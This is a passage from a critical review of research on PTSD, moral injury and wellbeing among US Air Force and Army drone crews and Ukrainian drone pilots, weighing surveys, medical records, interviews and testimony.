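Norrholm and colleagues summarise a later study of Air Force personnel that extended to June 2019 and included drone crew members who were not pilots. Pilots of both drones and crewed aircraft had a lower risk of mental and behavioural problems than people in other Air Force jobs. The other drone crew members had about the same risk as people in those jobs. Sleep disorders were more common in all three groups than in those jobs.

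This is hard to reconcile with the same review's general conclusion that drone crews have more psychiatric symptoms than crews of crewed aircraft. Air Force Times repeated that conclusion in *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026), its report on the study Congress has ordered. The conclusion may hold for symptoms in surveys, but the diagnoses in Air Force records do not support it for pilots.

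### Operators in the US Army

The largest study of drone operators, *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022), used personnel and medical records to follow 678,548 enlisted Army soldiers from 2012 to 2014. Of these, 2,856 worked as drone operators at some point. Army drones mostly fly lower and over shorter distances than the Air Force's. Their operators may belong to the unit they are watching over, so they can see people they know being wounded or killed. The operators mostly do surveillance, but one Army drone, the Gray Eagle, carries missiles.

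Doctors diagnosed PTSD in 93 of the operators, or 3.26 per cent, and in 6.87 per cent of the other soldiers. Other differences between the groups explain part of this gap. Operators were younger on average, scored higher on the Army's aptitude test and were somewhat less likely to have been deployed to combat, and each of these was associated with a lower risk of diagnosis. After adjusting for such differences, Nelson and colleagues estimated that the hazard of a PTSD diagnosis, meaning the rate at which undiagnosed people receive their first one, was 34 per cent lower among operators. The plausible range was 20 to 46 per cent lower.

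Operators were also 35 per cent less likely to be screened with a PTSD questionnaire. This could mean that fewer of them had symptoms worth checking, or that they avoided being checked. If operators went for help only when they were very ill, those who took the questionnaire should have scored higher than other soldiers. Their scores were slightly lower, and after adjustment there was no significant difference. This is only weak evidence against the second explanation, because just 178 operators took the questionnaire and they may have played down their symptoms when answering it.

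The 34 per cent is harder to interpret because Nelson and colleagues adjusted for each soldier's latest screening score, or for having none. The figure therefore compares operators with other soldiers at the same level of recorded symptoms. A high score is itself a sign of PTSD, so the adjustment removes part of any effect that drone work has on symptoms. Operators had fewer screenings and, if anything, lower scores, so the adjustment probably made their advantage look smaller than it was.

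The study also followed soldiers for only about two and a half years on average, and only while they were in the Army, so it does not count those who became ill later or sought help only after leaving. Nelson and colleagues regard their findings as reassuring but say that longer-term effects remain an open question.

A recent review, *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, misreports this study. In it, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026) write that Nelson found PTSD in 8.2 per cent of operators within 24 months, but Nelson's paper gives 3.26 per cent. The wrong figure reverses the finding by putting operators above the 6.87 per cent for other soldiers. It may come from confusion with a figure from Norrholm and colleagues, who give 8.2 per cent as the share of drone operators who received *any* mental health diagnosis in their first two years. Xue and colleagues also cite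 Nelson for higher burnout among crews who carry out strikes than among those who only watch, but Nelson and colleagues did not measure burnout and treated all Army operators as one group.

### Why surveys and records differ

The surveys and medical records disagree partly because they count different things. The surveys count people who had certain symptoms in the past month, whether or not they saw a doctor, while the records count people whom a doctor diagnosed. In the Air Force survey, 4.34 per cent fitted the symptom pattern, compared with a rate below 1 per cent in the records. The gap is much smaller if one uses the 1.57 per cent with high scores. The two groups also differ, because about half of the survey's respondents were enlisted and Otto and Webber studied only pilots.

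Some people don't appear in the records because they fear the consequences of reporting symptoms. Chappelle and colleagues note that an airman may worry about his promotion, his medical fitness to fly, his security clearance or his place in sensitive operations. Pilots have the most to lose, which could help explain why they have fewer diagnoses than other airmen but more sleep disorders. Reporting bad sleep to a doctor is probably less risky for a career than reporting depression.

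An anonymous survey reduces this fear but doesn't remove it. Operators received the link to the 2012 questionnaire in an e-mail from their commanders, and the questionnaire asked for their gender, age, rank, marital status, shift and working hours. Squadrons averaged about 64 respondents, and only one in eight respondents was a woman, so a female pilot in her late thirties might well have thought somebody could identify her. The PTSD checklist also has no built-in test for people who understate their symptoms. For these reasons, Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues think the true rate may be higher than their survey found.

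Concealment is a less convincing explanation of the Army result. All soldiers have reasons to hide mental illness, so concealment would produce a lower rate among drone operators only if they hid it more than others. Nelson and colleagues consider this possible, since operators may fear medical restrictions on their duties, but the records contain no direct evidence of it.

Selection can lower the rates in both kinds of study. Armed forces choose drone operators partly for their aptitude and mental resilience, and people who cope badly may leave early. In Israel, only a small proportion of trainees complete the course. Nelson and colleagues could adjust for test scores, but not for temperament or a soldier's decision to apply. A low rate of PTSD among operators therefore does not show that the work would be equally safe for anyone.

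The choice of comparison group can make the same crews look fragile or robust.

| Comparison group | Measure | Drone operators | Comparison group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-combatant airmen, 2010 | High PTSD score | 5% | 2% | Chappelle and colleagues |
| Soldiers back from Iraq or Afghanistan | High level of PTSD symptoms | 5% | 12–17% | Chappelle and colleagues |
| Other enlisted soldiers, 2012–2014 | PTSD diagnosis, unadjusted | 3.26% | 6.87% | Nelson and colleagues |

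Airmen who work in offices are the more useful comparison for judging whether drone work is harmful, because they show roughly how service life affects people without combat. Soldiers back from Afghanistan are a better comparison for judging whether drone work is less harmful than fighting on the ground. The enlisted soldiers in Nelson's study include both infantrymen with recent combat experience, who raise the group's PTSD rate, and clerks who never left the United States, who lower it. Adjusting for deployment helps, but it does not show how the risk among drone operators compares with that in any particular job.

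### What counts as trauma

Norrholm and colleagues explain that the fifth edition of the diagnostic manual, published in 2013, changed which events can lead to a diagnosis of PTSD. It added repeated or indirect contact with distressing details of an event, usually through a person's job. It excludes events people see on television or other screens unless the viewing is part of their work, so a drone operator who watches a killing on duty can qualify.

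Otto and Webber's data end in 2011, when doctors still used the older definition. That definition included witnessing death, but a doctor might have hesitated to apply it to a pilot who saw a death on a monitor thousands of kilometres away. The Army records cover years before and after the definition changed. Some writers still describe the new definition as narrower than it is. Xue and colleagues, for example, state that drone operators often do not meet it because they face no direct threat.

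Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2019) found that 6.15 per cent of the drone operators they surveyed met the new edition's symptom criteria for PTSD. PTSD may not have become more common since 2012, because the criteria had changed and, given the operators who did not respond to the earlier survey, the rate then could also have been 6.15 per cent.

Operators may also apply an outdated definition to themselves. Norrholm and colleagues describe two veterans, one of whom, called Jane, investigated possible errors in drone missions for the Air Force. She watched recordings of collisions and unintended deaths, often several times over. After three years she became irritable and withdrawn, and later she had nightmares of being present at the events. She sought treatment only several years afterwards, when her partner urged her to. When told she had PTSD, she objected that she had never been deployed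 and had "just watched videos". Until then, no count of diagnoses would have included her illness, and she might not have reported it in a survey of combat stress either.

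## What operators report about killing and moral injury

Reaper crews that kill from a home base are safe while they do it, so researchers who think the killing harms them have focused more on guilt and shame than on fear. Many of these researchers call the resulting harm moral injury.

An older theory, from the US Army psychologist Dave Grossman, holds that killing becomes easier and less traumatic as distance from the victim grows, which implies that drone crews should feel very little. According to *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, he found no refusals to kill and no psychiatric trauma among people who killed at ranges where they could see the enemy only through binoculars, radar or a remote camera. Enemark (2023), in *Moralities of Drone Violence*, replies that distance protects the killer only if it hides the victim, and a drone's camera brings the victim into view.

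Enemark describes how killing by drone might lead to moral injury. During long surveillance, a crew sees a man shop, pray and play with his children, and finds it harder to think of him as just a target. After the strike, the camera shows his body and his grieving family. The crew members cannot tell themselves that they killed in a fight in which they might have died. Then they drive home to a place where killing is a crime. Fitzsimmons and Sangha had earlier explained combat stress among drone crews in a similar way in *Killing in High Definition*, relying largely on operators' statements to the press.

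### Familiar targets and graphic video

Joseph Campo, an Air Force lieutenant colonel who had flown F-16s, Predators and Reapers, interviewed 111 pilots and sensor operators from 13 squadrons, all of whom had killed by remote control. About 74 per cent reported an emotional response, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not Playing Around*, but Campo counted positive emotions as well as negative ones.

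Individual stories support the idea that familiarity makes killing harder. Fitzsimmons and Sangha quote a member of the Air Force who helped watch a bomb-maker for weeks and saw him play football with his two daughters. The Intercept's *The Psychological Tolls and Moral Hazards of Drone Warfare* describes an intelligence analyst whose team followed a man around the clock for six months. The analyst, a father himself, had no doubt that the man was a good father and found the strike emotionally difficult. Another operator told Wayne Phelps, the retired Marine officer who interviewed drone crews for a book, that he wished his target had been "just a guy in a car that we didn't know".

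Yet Campo found no appreciable difference in reactions between crews who had tracked a target for a long time and those who had not. Watching a target may also make crews hate him more. The Predator pilot Matt Martin wrote that, after seeing atrocities by followers of the al-Qaeda ally Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, nothing in his career would have satisfied him more than helping to take Zarqawi down. If surveillance makes some crews sympathise with a target and others despise him, the two effects could cancel out in the average. Campo's sample may also have been too small to reveal a modest effect. Still, his result counts against the claim that long observation generally makes killing more distressing.

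He also found no sign that high-definition video changed how crews reacted to killing. But the older video was already clear enough to show a person dying, so this does not mean that the aftermath is harmless to watch. The content of the video may matter more than its sharpness. When Phelps asked operators about their worst day, many described what they saw after a strike. One sensor operator had watched a boy pick up the pieces of his father, and said that the boy's face stayed in the mind more than the killing did.

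### Safety and the drive home

Soldiers have traditionally justified killing partly on the grounds that the enemy could kill them. Enemark cites the 1991 Gulf War, when American pilots attacked Iraqi troops retreating from Kuwait by road. One pilot reportedly compared it to "shooting fish in a barrel", and others disliked firing at men who could not defend themselves. Drone crews are safer still, and Enemark suggests that they may find it easier to justify a strike that protects soldiers under fire, because somebody on their own side is then in danger.

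Campo's interviews complicate this suggestion. In his study, rates of psychological response were highest when friendly troops were in danger or bystanders were harmed or nearly harmed. Such a response could be pride at having saved someone, so the finding does not refute Enemark, but it does suggest that missions to protect troops bring their own emotional strain. Dave Blair, who flew gunships over Iraq before Predators, and Karen House, a counsellor to drone crews, write that experiencing something oneself is very different from watching it happen to someone one cares about. Crew members may suffer because they are safe and helpless while others are dying, even if they never doubt that killing the attackers is right.

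The drive home could harm operators in two ways. Enemark thinks that daily contact with civilian life keeps reminding operators that killing is normally forbidden, so they struggle to see themselves as both good soldiers and good people. Fitzsimmons and Sangha emphasise loneliness, because operators who commute leave behind the only people they could discuss a strike with. Campo found evidence for the second explanation in that crew members were more than three times as likely to report negative emotions after their first strike if their squadrons did not usually socialise after missions. But squadrons that socialise may also have better leaders or easier schedules, which could explain part of the difference.

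According to *Not so remote drone warfare*, which draws on interviews with French crews, the image of a pilot who kills between shopping and dinner with his family is only partly accurate. Comparing French crews posted to the Sahel with American crews who went home every night might show how much the commute matters, if researchers accounted for other differences between the two forces.

Preparation also seems to matter. Campo found more negative reactions among crew members who felt unready to kill, including some who had joined drone units straight from training and some former transport or reconnaissance pilots. Former fighter and bomber pilots reacted less badly. Sensor operators reported more negative reactions than pilots, although another study of drone crews had found relatively few sensor operators in its highly distressed group. The two findings are compatible, because a person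 can react badly to a first killing without being generally distressed years later.

### Bystanders and a sense of responsibility

Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2019) examined particular combat events in *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria*, an online survey of 715 Air Force drone personnel who had all watched at least one traumatic event as it happened. About 44 of them (6.15 per cent) met the symptom criteria for PTSD. The odds were higher for people who worked 51 hours a week or more and for those aged 31 to 40.

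Two kinds of event also predicted symptoms: seeing enemy forces kill civilian bystanders, and feeling partly responsible for the injury or death of bystanders. The more such events respondents reported, the more likely they were to meet the criteria, whether or not anyone had anticipated the risk to the bystanders. The first kind involves no killing by the crew and resembles the experience of the British sensor operator who watched a beheading he could not stop.

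This association does not establish that the events caused the symptoms, because respondents described both in the same questionnaire. PTSD may lead a person to remember more deaths or to feel responsible for them. The two measures also overlap, because the PTSD checklist asks about self-blame, guilt and shame, so a person who feels responsible for a death is likely to score higher for that reason alone. People who have seen many bystanders die have probably also served longer, worked more nights and seen more violence of other kinds. Everyone in the sample had seen at least one traumatic event, so there was no unexposed group for comparison, and the sample would miss anyone who had already left the service because of what they saw.

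Researchers could separate some of these explanations by following crews from their first week and taking the number of strikes and deaths from mission records instead of memory. The Air Force has such records, but outsiders cannot access them.

*A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, 2026) measured moral injury itself in about 370 drone personnel. It distinguished distress over what people had witnessed, distress over their own acts, and a feeling of betrayal. Events involving non-combatants and events for which people felt responsible had especially strong links to moral injury, above all to distress over what they had witnessed. People who felt supported by their leaders reported less betrayal.

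These results agree with those of 2019 and have some of the same weaknesses. The moral injury questionnaire covers transgressions people have seen or committed, so it partly measures exposure a second time. Colon Rivera and colleagues also tested whether support from leaders or peers weakened the link between events and injury. They ran 128 such tests, and the share of significant results was two to three times what chance would produce, so between a third and a half of the significant results could be flukes. The researchers also warn that people with more morally injurious experiences may be more likely to leave, which would distort the pattern among those who remain.

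### The range of testimony

The best-known former operators have described guilt and grief. Brandon Bryant, a sensor operator diagnosed with PTSD, watched on a thermal camera as a man bled to death from a severed leg and his body cooled to the colour of the ground. Bryant also said he found it hard to guide a missile at a man he had seen with his children. Heather Linebaugh, who watched video of Afghanistan for the drone programme, said the picture was often so poor that she and her colleagues wondered whether they had killed the right people. Such doubts may never end, because operators can seldom find out who the dead were.

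Other operators describe satisfaction. In his memoir *Predator*, Martin admits that he felt a thrill as he prepared to fire and was almost ashamed of it. He also describes two boys on a bicycle who rode into view after he had launched a missile. As the missile struck, he remembered carrying his sister on his handlebars. Enemark quotes an Air Force officer who defined success as being able to say he had saved soldiers that day by hitting the men shooting at them.

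Some operators report little feeling for the people they kill. Colonel D. Scott Brenton, a Reaper pilot, said that he was not emotionally attached to the people he fought and simply did his duty, but that the hair on the back of his neck still stood up when the order to fire came, as it had when he flew an F-16. Another operator said that he and his colleagues "compartmentalize the job like anyone else". The man interviewed for the film *5,000 Feet is the Best* talked about monotony and said he had once watched the same house for a month, at least eleven hours a day.

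More than 20 per cent of Campo's interviewees reported both positive and negative emotions about the same event. One was elated after his first strike and sad the next day, though he never doubted that the men had to die. Another felt like "a complete failure" because some of the enemy had survived, not out of remorse. He recovered when the controller on the ground telephoned to say that the strike had helped his troops to escape.

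Peter Lee interviewed 45 serving and 21 former members of British Reaper crews, along with 24 spouses and partners. He writes in The Psychologist that the interviews showed operators were acutely aware of what they were doing, although he too had once assumed they must be morally disengaged from killing. As he watched on a screen while a crew killed enemy fighters, Lee himself smelled burnt flesh and disinfectant, as he had years earlier when he cared for wounded soldiers.

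A few operators refuse to fire. About four per cent of Campo's interviewees, only four or five people, had avoided a strike so as not to kill, and half of these had tried to hide it from their leaders. They admitted this to Campo, a senior officer, which suggests that at least some interviewees were frank with him, although others may have been more guarded. Lee describes a British pilot who had every approval for a strike on an armed man leaving a Taliban compound. The pilot thought the man was probably a farmer and refused to shoot, although the controller on the ground accused him of exposing troops to danger.

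### The video-game player and the new Eichmann

Edney-Browne points out that former operators describe their victims in detail, imagine their last moments and recognise their own families in them. She uses such testimony to dispute two familiar images of the drone operator, as a video-game player who hardly notices that the figures on the screen are people and as a new Adolf Eichmann, a functionary whom technology shields from the reality of the killing. She suggests, though nobody has tested the idea, that people who follow friends on a phone map every day are used to treating a dot on a screen as a person, and may treat a figure in drone video the same way.

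She thinks the accounts of a few former operators may apply to many others who cannot or do not want to speak. Natalia Jevglevskaja and Jai Galliott are more doubtful. They found only three book-length memoirs, and they think press interest in trauma has made a few people, such as Bryant, unusually prominent. Writers on both sides quote the same handful of speakers. In *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Jevglevskaja and Galliott show that the testimony can support nearly any picture of the operator, including parts of the one Edney-Browne rejects. The man in *5,000 Feet is the Best* accepted the comparison with a video game, as long as one imagined playing the same level every day for four years. An experienced pilot who trained 19-year-old recruits worried that those who had grown up with shooting games might not grasp how serious the work was.

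Even a few operators who felt for the people they killed are enough to disprove critics' claim that the technology *always* numbs its users. Edney-Browne's evidence therefore refutes the two images in their absolute form, but the warning about generalising is right because this evidence cannot show what the typical operator feels. Campo's larger sample helps, since none of his 111 interviewees thought the work was like a video game. But crews know the comparison is an insult, so they have a reason to reject it whatever they feel.

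Empathy also does not fully answer the comparison with Eichmann, because Hannah Arendt's central charge was that he did not think about what he was doing. An operator can grieve for a victim without ever asking whether the strike was justified. An operator who has no strong feelings, as is true of some of those who compartmentalise, may have considered that question carefully.

### Whether guilt shows that a killing was wrong

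People disagree about moral injury partly because they define it differently. The psychologist Brett Litz and his colleagues define it by an act that "violates assumptions and beliefs about right and wrong". By this definition, people with moral injury believe they did wrong, but they may be mistaken. Kent Drescher and his colleagues refer to the "perpetration of immoral acts", which makes actual wrongdoing part of the concept. A psychologist who applied their definition strictly would have to decide whether the strike was wrong before diagnosing the pilot. The Marines prefer the term "inner conflict", which does not require that judgement.

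People can feel terrible about harm they caused through no fault of their own. The philosopher Bernard Williams called this feeling "agent-regret". His example was a lorry driver who blamelessly runs over a child. Everyone tries to console the driver, but they would think less of him if he felt no worse than someone who had only seen the accident. A pilot who kills a bystander despite every precaution may feel something similar.

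Enemark takes a position between these views. He holds that a lawful killing can still be wrong, or seem wrong to the person who did it, and that assuring operators they followed procedure may not help. He also objects to treating guilt purely as a mental health problem, because superiors could then dismiss an operator's criticism of a strike as a symptom even if it is correct.

Philosophers also disagree about killing without shared danger. According to The Intercept, Neil Renic argues that strikes far from any battlefield resemble executions more than war, because most of the people they kill cannot threaten anyone on the other side. If he is right, an operator's discomfort at killing from safety may be a response to a real wrong. Bradley Strawser argues that a state should use drones instead of riskier weapons whenever drones can do the same job as justly. On his view, the operator's safety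 counts in favour of the method, and guilt about it would be understandable but misplaced.

Operators react differently to similar strikes, so their guilt cannot settle this dispute, but it can be a good reason to investigate a strike. Crew members have often watched the target for longer than the people who approved the attack, and they may have noticed something that contradicts the file. Participants in a 2019 campaign in the Afghan province of Helmand described the strikes as killing for its own sake. Reporters found that commanders there had approved attacks on unarmed men suspected of carrying walkie-talkies. The men's lack of weapons would be a reason to question those strikes even if no operator had felt guilty.

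An operator's calm after a strike is also weak evidence that the strike was right. Adam Henschke, whose work Sixta Rinehart summarises, counts the gradual numbing of a person's moral character as a second kind of moral injury. People can get used to terrible things, but counting numbness as an injury makes moral injury difficult to test for, because both guilt and indifference would then be signs of it. Researchers would need other evidence of numbing, such as a change in how the same person judges similar cases over several years.

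### Concern for operators and concern for the dead

Critics object that sympathy for operators displaces sympathy for the people they kill. One review of a film about a drone pilot was headlined "Drone Operators Get PTSD, Civilians Die Nameless". Edney-Browne, who takes the objection seriously, adds that Western audiences already grieve more readily for Western lives than for the mostly Muslim victims of drone strikes. The Air Force surveys give the critics some support, since they record a bystander's death only as an event that an operator experienced.

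Enemark replies that recognising operators as victims need not mean taking the people hit by missiles less seriously, and he accepts that those people suffer far worse. He points out that operators are at risk of moral injury because they see their targets as human. Edney-Browne also rejects the choice between caring for soldiers and caring for civilians. She adds that psychological harm to operators undermines the official argument that drones keep soldiers safe.

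This answers the objection in principle, but in practice much depends on what armed forces do to help their crews. Phelps suggests that crews use technical language for the people they target, and that those who watch a man's family should not also fire the missile or see the family's grief. The critics' worry is justified for these measures, which might spare operators some pain but would do so by making the target less human to the person who kills him. The measures would also restore some of the separation between watching and killing that, in Asaro's account, the armed drone had removed.

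Enemark would reject such remedies, because he requires that any protection for operators also reduce the risk to the people under the drone. He would leave operators exposed to some risk of moral injury, since their reluctance may prevent a wrongful strike. He proposes letting them discuss their doubts openly and, following the political theorist Janina Dill, letting them refuse individual strikes on grounds of conscience. Operators would then bear a psychological risk for the benefit of strangers, which is defensible because they have the power to kill them.

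Refusing a strike may not save the target, however. A special operations pilot told Phelps that members of a military drone unit had refused to kill Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen in Yemen, because they thought it illegal to do so without a trial. He said that the unit's commander lost his post and the CIA took over the task, but his account is uncorroborated. A drone strike killed al-Awlaki in September 2011. A right to refuse protects the operator's conscience, but it protects the target only if commanders reconsider the strike instead of finding another crew.

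## What is known about drone pilots in Ukraine

Some Ukrainian drone pilots kill several people in a day. "We are doing this every day, nonstop," a man told reporters in Michigan Public's *Inside a secret Ukrainian drone command post* (2024).

The Ukrainian government does not publish the number of drone pilots. In Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?*, pilots and commanders estimated that 25,000 to 40,000 were active in 2026, out of about 80,000 people who worked with drones in some way. By comparison, the US Air Force had about 1,300 Predator and Reaper pilots in 2019.

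### The Veteran Hub study

*UAV Operators' Return to Civilian Life* (Skorokhod, Zlobina and Kudelia, 2026) gives the fullest account of how this work affects people. The study was done for Veteran Hub, a Ukrainian network that supports former soldiers. Between March and June 2026, its interviewers spoke to 39 veterans who had flown drones in the combat area and had left the forces within the previous two years. Thirty-five were men and four women. Thirty-two had flown strike missions, and the other seven had flown only non-strike missions, such as reconnaissance. Twenty-seven had combat experience before they became drone operators.

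All 39 participants had originally volunteered for the military. They joined the study through Veteran Hub's clients and social media, and through drone schools, military technology companies and other partners, so people without such contacts were less likely to take part. The researchers excluded veterans whose combat injuries prevented them from living independently. To avoid causing harm, they also told interviewers not to ask detailed questions about losses or traumatic events. The study can therefore show what kinds of problems pilots have, but not how common they are, and it may have missed experiences that participants did not raise themselves.

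### Recruitment and training

Early in the full-scale war, people often became pilots by chance. One veteran told Veteran Hub that his company commander picked him because he was the youngest in a unit of mostly miners. Others wanted to fly but met resistance. When one asked his battalion commander to have soldiers trained on donated drones, the commander told him that the priority was keeping the paperwork in order.

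Civilians can now sign a contract that guarantees them a drone post, and serving soldiers must pass a certified course before they transfer to one. Manufacturers also recruit. *Why Drone Producers Should Invest in Training Operators* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) describes how the company Athlon Avia helps volunteers choose a unit and then trains them on its reconnaissance drone.

The length of training varies widely. Instructors at an army training centre told Kyiv Post that a course takes 39 days for the Mavic, a small Chinese quadcopter, and 40 to 45 days for the Vampire, a heavy bomber drone. Training on first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are flown through video goggles, takes close to two months. Athlon Avia's basic course lasts at least four weeks. But The Guardian reported in November 2025 that trainees were getting an intensive 15-day course before going to a frontline post.

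Pilots may reach the front after two weeks of training, but they need longer to become competent. In *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025), a trainer in a National Guard drone unit says that a complete novice needs at least three months to reach beginner level, partly because FPV pilots must also be able to repair their drones. In one brigade, new pilots fly in combat under supervision for about three months after flight school before they can do most missions alone.

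Ukraine's defence ministry counted more than 5,000 drone operators trained in 2025, according to Militarnyi's *More than 5,000 UAV Operators Trained for Ukrainian Defense Forces*. One manufacturer, Skyfall, says its schools have trained more than 20,000 since 2023, including experienced pilots switching to another drone. The two figures probably measure different things, and neither shows how many pilots are still flying.

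### Working as a target

A drone crew usually has two or three people, who may also drive, repair the drones and handle explosives. Most of the veterans in the Veteran Hub study spent a few days to two weeks at a position, then rested for two to seven days. Staff shortages could make these stays much longer. One man stayed at his position for 29 days, and another was away from his for only 21 days in nine months.

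Some crews worked four hours on and four hours off around the clock. After a shift, the pilot briefed his replacement, ate and slept, unless an emergency called him back. Even an eight-hour break could include drone maintenance and preparation for the next mission. These pilots often could not get a full night's sleep on any schedule, while American crews struggled with shifts that changed every few weeks. Earlier in the war, many Ukrainian crews went out in the morning and came back in the evening. Crews now stay at their positions for longer because Russian drones can attack them as they travel.

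Russian forces hunt drone pilots because the pilots find targets for the artillery and warn the infantry of attacks. "You understand very quickly that drone operators are hunted," a woman pilot said in a Guardian interview quoted by Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university publication. The article, *‘Drone operators are hunted. You feel it from your first day’* (2025), is based on interviews with three women about why they joined. Instructors and commanders estimated that several dozen women were flying drones or in advanced training. In an interview with Jacobsen, Oleksandr Korzh spoke of hundreds of women in drone-related units, a broader category. Skorokhod and colleagues found no difference between women's and men's work as operators, but their study included only four women and could have missed a difference.

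A pilot wearing FPV goggles cannot see his surroundings, which makes him feel less safe, particularly when he works without a partner. Drones were often scarce, and volunteers or the pilots themselves sometimes paid for them, so some pilots crossed open and possibly mined ground to recover crashed ones. Pilots with children were more likely than others to describe the danger as one of the hardest parts of the job.

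The veterans also reported eye strain and weight gain, which one man put down to constant night work. Many had slept badly after leaving the forces, and almost all felt this had made it harder to adapt to civilian life. One slept about three hours a day for a year. Another, who had no military experience before he flew drones, had nightmares about being surrounded. A third, who dreamed of explosions and crawled under a wardrobe, had served in another role first, so his symptoms may come partly from that. These complaints would be familiar to many infantry veterans, and none of the 39 named a problem that only drone operators have.

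### Striking and watching

Most of Skorokhod and colleagues' respondents said that working through a screen did not make combat feel less real, though the researchers had expected it might. Several explained that they shared a radio channel with the infantry and could hear the wounded. Three servicewomen told Ward much the same in *‘In war you can’t start over’* and rejected the comparison with a video game. But one man in the Veteran Hub study said that some pilots enjoyed "this game". Another said he had kept his sanity by treating each death as a tick in a report.

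The study found no grounds to conclude that killing the enemy had by itself seriously harmed the pilots' mental health. Many were pleased or even euphoric after a hit because they believed it protected Ukrainian soldiers. For some, the feeling faded with repetition. One pilot killed at first in anger and then with excitement, refusing to drink his morning coffee until he had hit someone. Eventually he felt only that he was at work.

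The comparison between pilots who had carried out strikes and those who had not is weak, because the second group had only seven people, and they too could see strikes and bodies on their screens. Some pilots in the study described emotional numbness, and one said he no longer saw Russian soldiers as people like himself. Killing can therefore change pilots without distressing them. Others did find it distressing, including one who thought of Ukrainian soldiers every time he struck, because the same could happen to them.

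Many respondents found it harder to watch without being able to act. They guided assault groups whose members they knew, and could see a soldier wounded or surrounded. One man had watched enemy drones kill Ukrainian soldiers on his own monitor. Another had searched for the dead, flying low enough to recognise them. Campo's American interviewees also reacted strongly when friendly troops were in danger. The Ukrainian accounts suggest that moving a troubled pilot from strikes to reconnaissance might not help.

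The type of drone affects how a crew kills. According to The Times' *Inside Ukraine’s deadly drone war*, Vampire crews follow a precise set of instructions before they drop a bomb, while FPV teams urge each other on as the drone dives. Supervision also varies, and pilots in some units had considerable freedom to decide where to fly and what to hit. Respondents described a rule against striking when civilians were in the target area, and many said that officers above the pilot usually made such decisions. One crew did not bomb Russian soldiers in a building because civilians were sheltering in the basement. Other strikes went ahead even though civilians were present. One participant justified this by saying that a brigade's mission was to protect its infantry.

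### Pilots who say they sleep well

Some serving pilots give a much more positive account. In May 2026, 19 teams competed in a drone contest at Truskavets in western Ukraine. A reporter for Kyiv Post's *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots* (2026) asked nine of the pilots how they felt about the soldiers they had killed or maimed, and how they slept. All nine said they slept fine, and several called any Russian soldier on Ukrainian soil a legitimate target. One, who estimated that he had hit more than 500 soldiers, admitted to taking "some pleasure" in it. Another said he did not like killing but thought of each attack as preventing one on his comrades.

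No commanders or press officers sat in on the interviews, which makes the answers more credible. But most competitors were picked from front-line units, and others from experienced instructors. A pilot who had broken down, left the forces or died could not have competed, and a badly exhausted one was unlikely to be chosen. Some of the nine had moved on to training or manufacturing. Nine people would be too few even in a random sample. If a quarter of all pilots slept badly, a random group of nine would include no bad sleepers about one time in 13.

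Their answers are also compatible with the Veteran Hub study. The newspaper asked about sleep in connection with killing, whereas the veterans also linked their poor sleep to shift work, danger and injuries. Some people may sleep well during their service and have trouble only afterwards. Researchers would have to follow the same pilots from training into civilian life to find out whether this happens.

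### No clinical estimate of PTSD

Nobody appears to have published a clinical study of how common PTSD is among Ukrainian drone pilots. Hyland and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Clinician Assessed Rates of PTSD and Complex PTSD in a Medical‐Rehabilitation Sample* that there were no estimates for Ukrainian soldiers or veterans as a whole either. They recruited 590 soldiers with combat experience from three hospitals and rehabilitation centres, where trauma is probably more common than in the army at large.

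*Haunted by the hum of drones* (Videmšek, 2026), an article in *Geographical* magazine, gives a PTSD rate of 45.9 per cent for soldiers who had spent a long time on the battlefield. The figure apparently comes from a hospital sample, so it does not apply to all such soldiers, let alone to drone pilots. The article is mainly about the fear that drones cause in the soldiers beneath them. Pilots may share that fear when enemy drones hunt them, but a study of infantrymen under attack cannot show how flying drones affects pilots. PTSD rates for American drone crews are also of little use, because those crews were almost never in danger.

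Veteran Hub gave its respondents a World Health Organization questionnaire on quality of life. Eleven per cent scored in the high range, 57 per cent above average and 32 per cent in the average range, and nobody scored lower. These percentages cannot come from 39 answers, although the report says that everyone completed the questionnaire. The questionnaire measures satisfaction with health, relationships and living conditions, and someone with PTSD could score in the average range. Veteran Hub also says that its discussion of sleep problems does not cover veterans with a PTSD diagnosis.

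### After the war, during the war

Ukrainian veterans return to civilian life while the war is still going on, and many could serve again. Skorokhod and colleagues describe three ways their respondents saw themselves. Some felt like soldiers "on pause", kept in touch with their units and expected to go back. Others saw themselves mainly as veterans and either worked with other veterans or kept away from civilians. A third group wanted to be civilians again, and some of them hid their military past. Guilt towards comrades still at the front was common, even among people who were fully entitled to leave.

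Flying experience can help former pilots find work. Some respondents had set up drone factories or a training centre, and others tested new models or worked as instructors. One man, declared medically unfit for service, was teaching children to fly drones. Only one respondent worked with drones in agriculture, the field the group found least attractive. The study probably overstates how many former pilots find such jobs, because the researchers recruited partly through drone schools and military technology companies.

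Knowing how to fly a drone did not guarantee a decent job. Most of the work was in certain regional centres, and some of it paid badly. A start-up offered one veteran 7,000 hryvnias a month, which he compared to a cleaner's wage. Another company told an experienced pilot that he would first have to spend months soldering circuit boards and working on batteries and motors. Some respondents were tired of drones, while others still flew them for pleasure.

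### Points for confirmed hits

Ukraine's government also rewards units for what their pilots hit. Under a scheme called Army of Drones Bonus, or ePoints, a unit uploads video of a strike and officials check it. The unit, rather than the individual pilot, then receives points to spend on drones and other equipment in an online shop. In 2025, killing a Russian soldier earned 6 points at first and 12 later, and destroying a tank earned 40. Capturing a soldier earned ten times as many points as killing one.

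Mykhailo Fedorov, who promoted the scheme as digital minister, defended it as a way to get scarce drones to the units that use them best. The videos also show planners which weapons work, and the government can change the army's priorities by changing the points awarded. Critics, including some soldiers, object that the scheme assigns a value to human life. They also worry that units will argue over who made a hit, attack vehicles that are already disabled, or choose targets for their points rather than their military importance.

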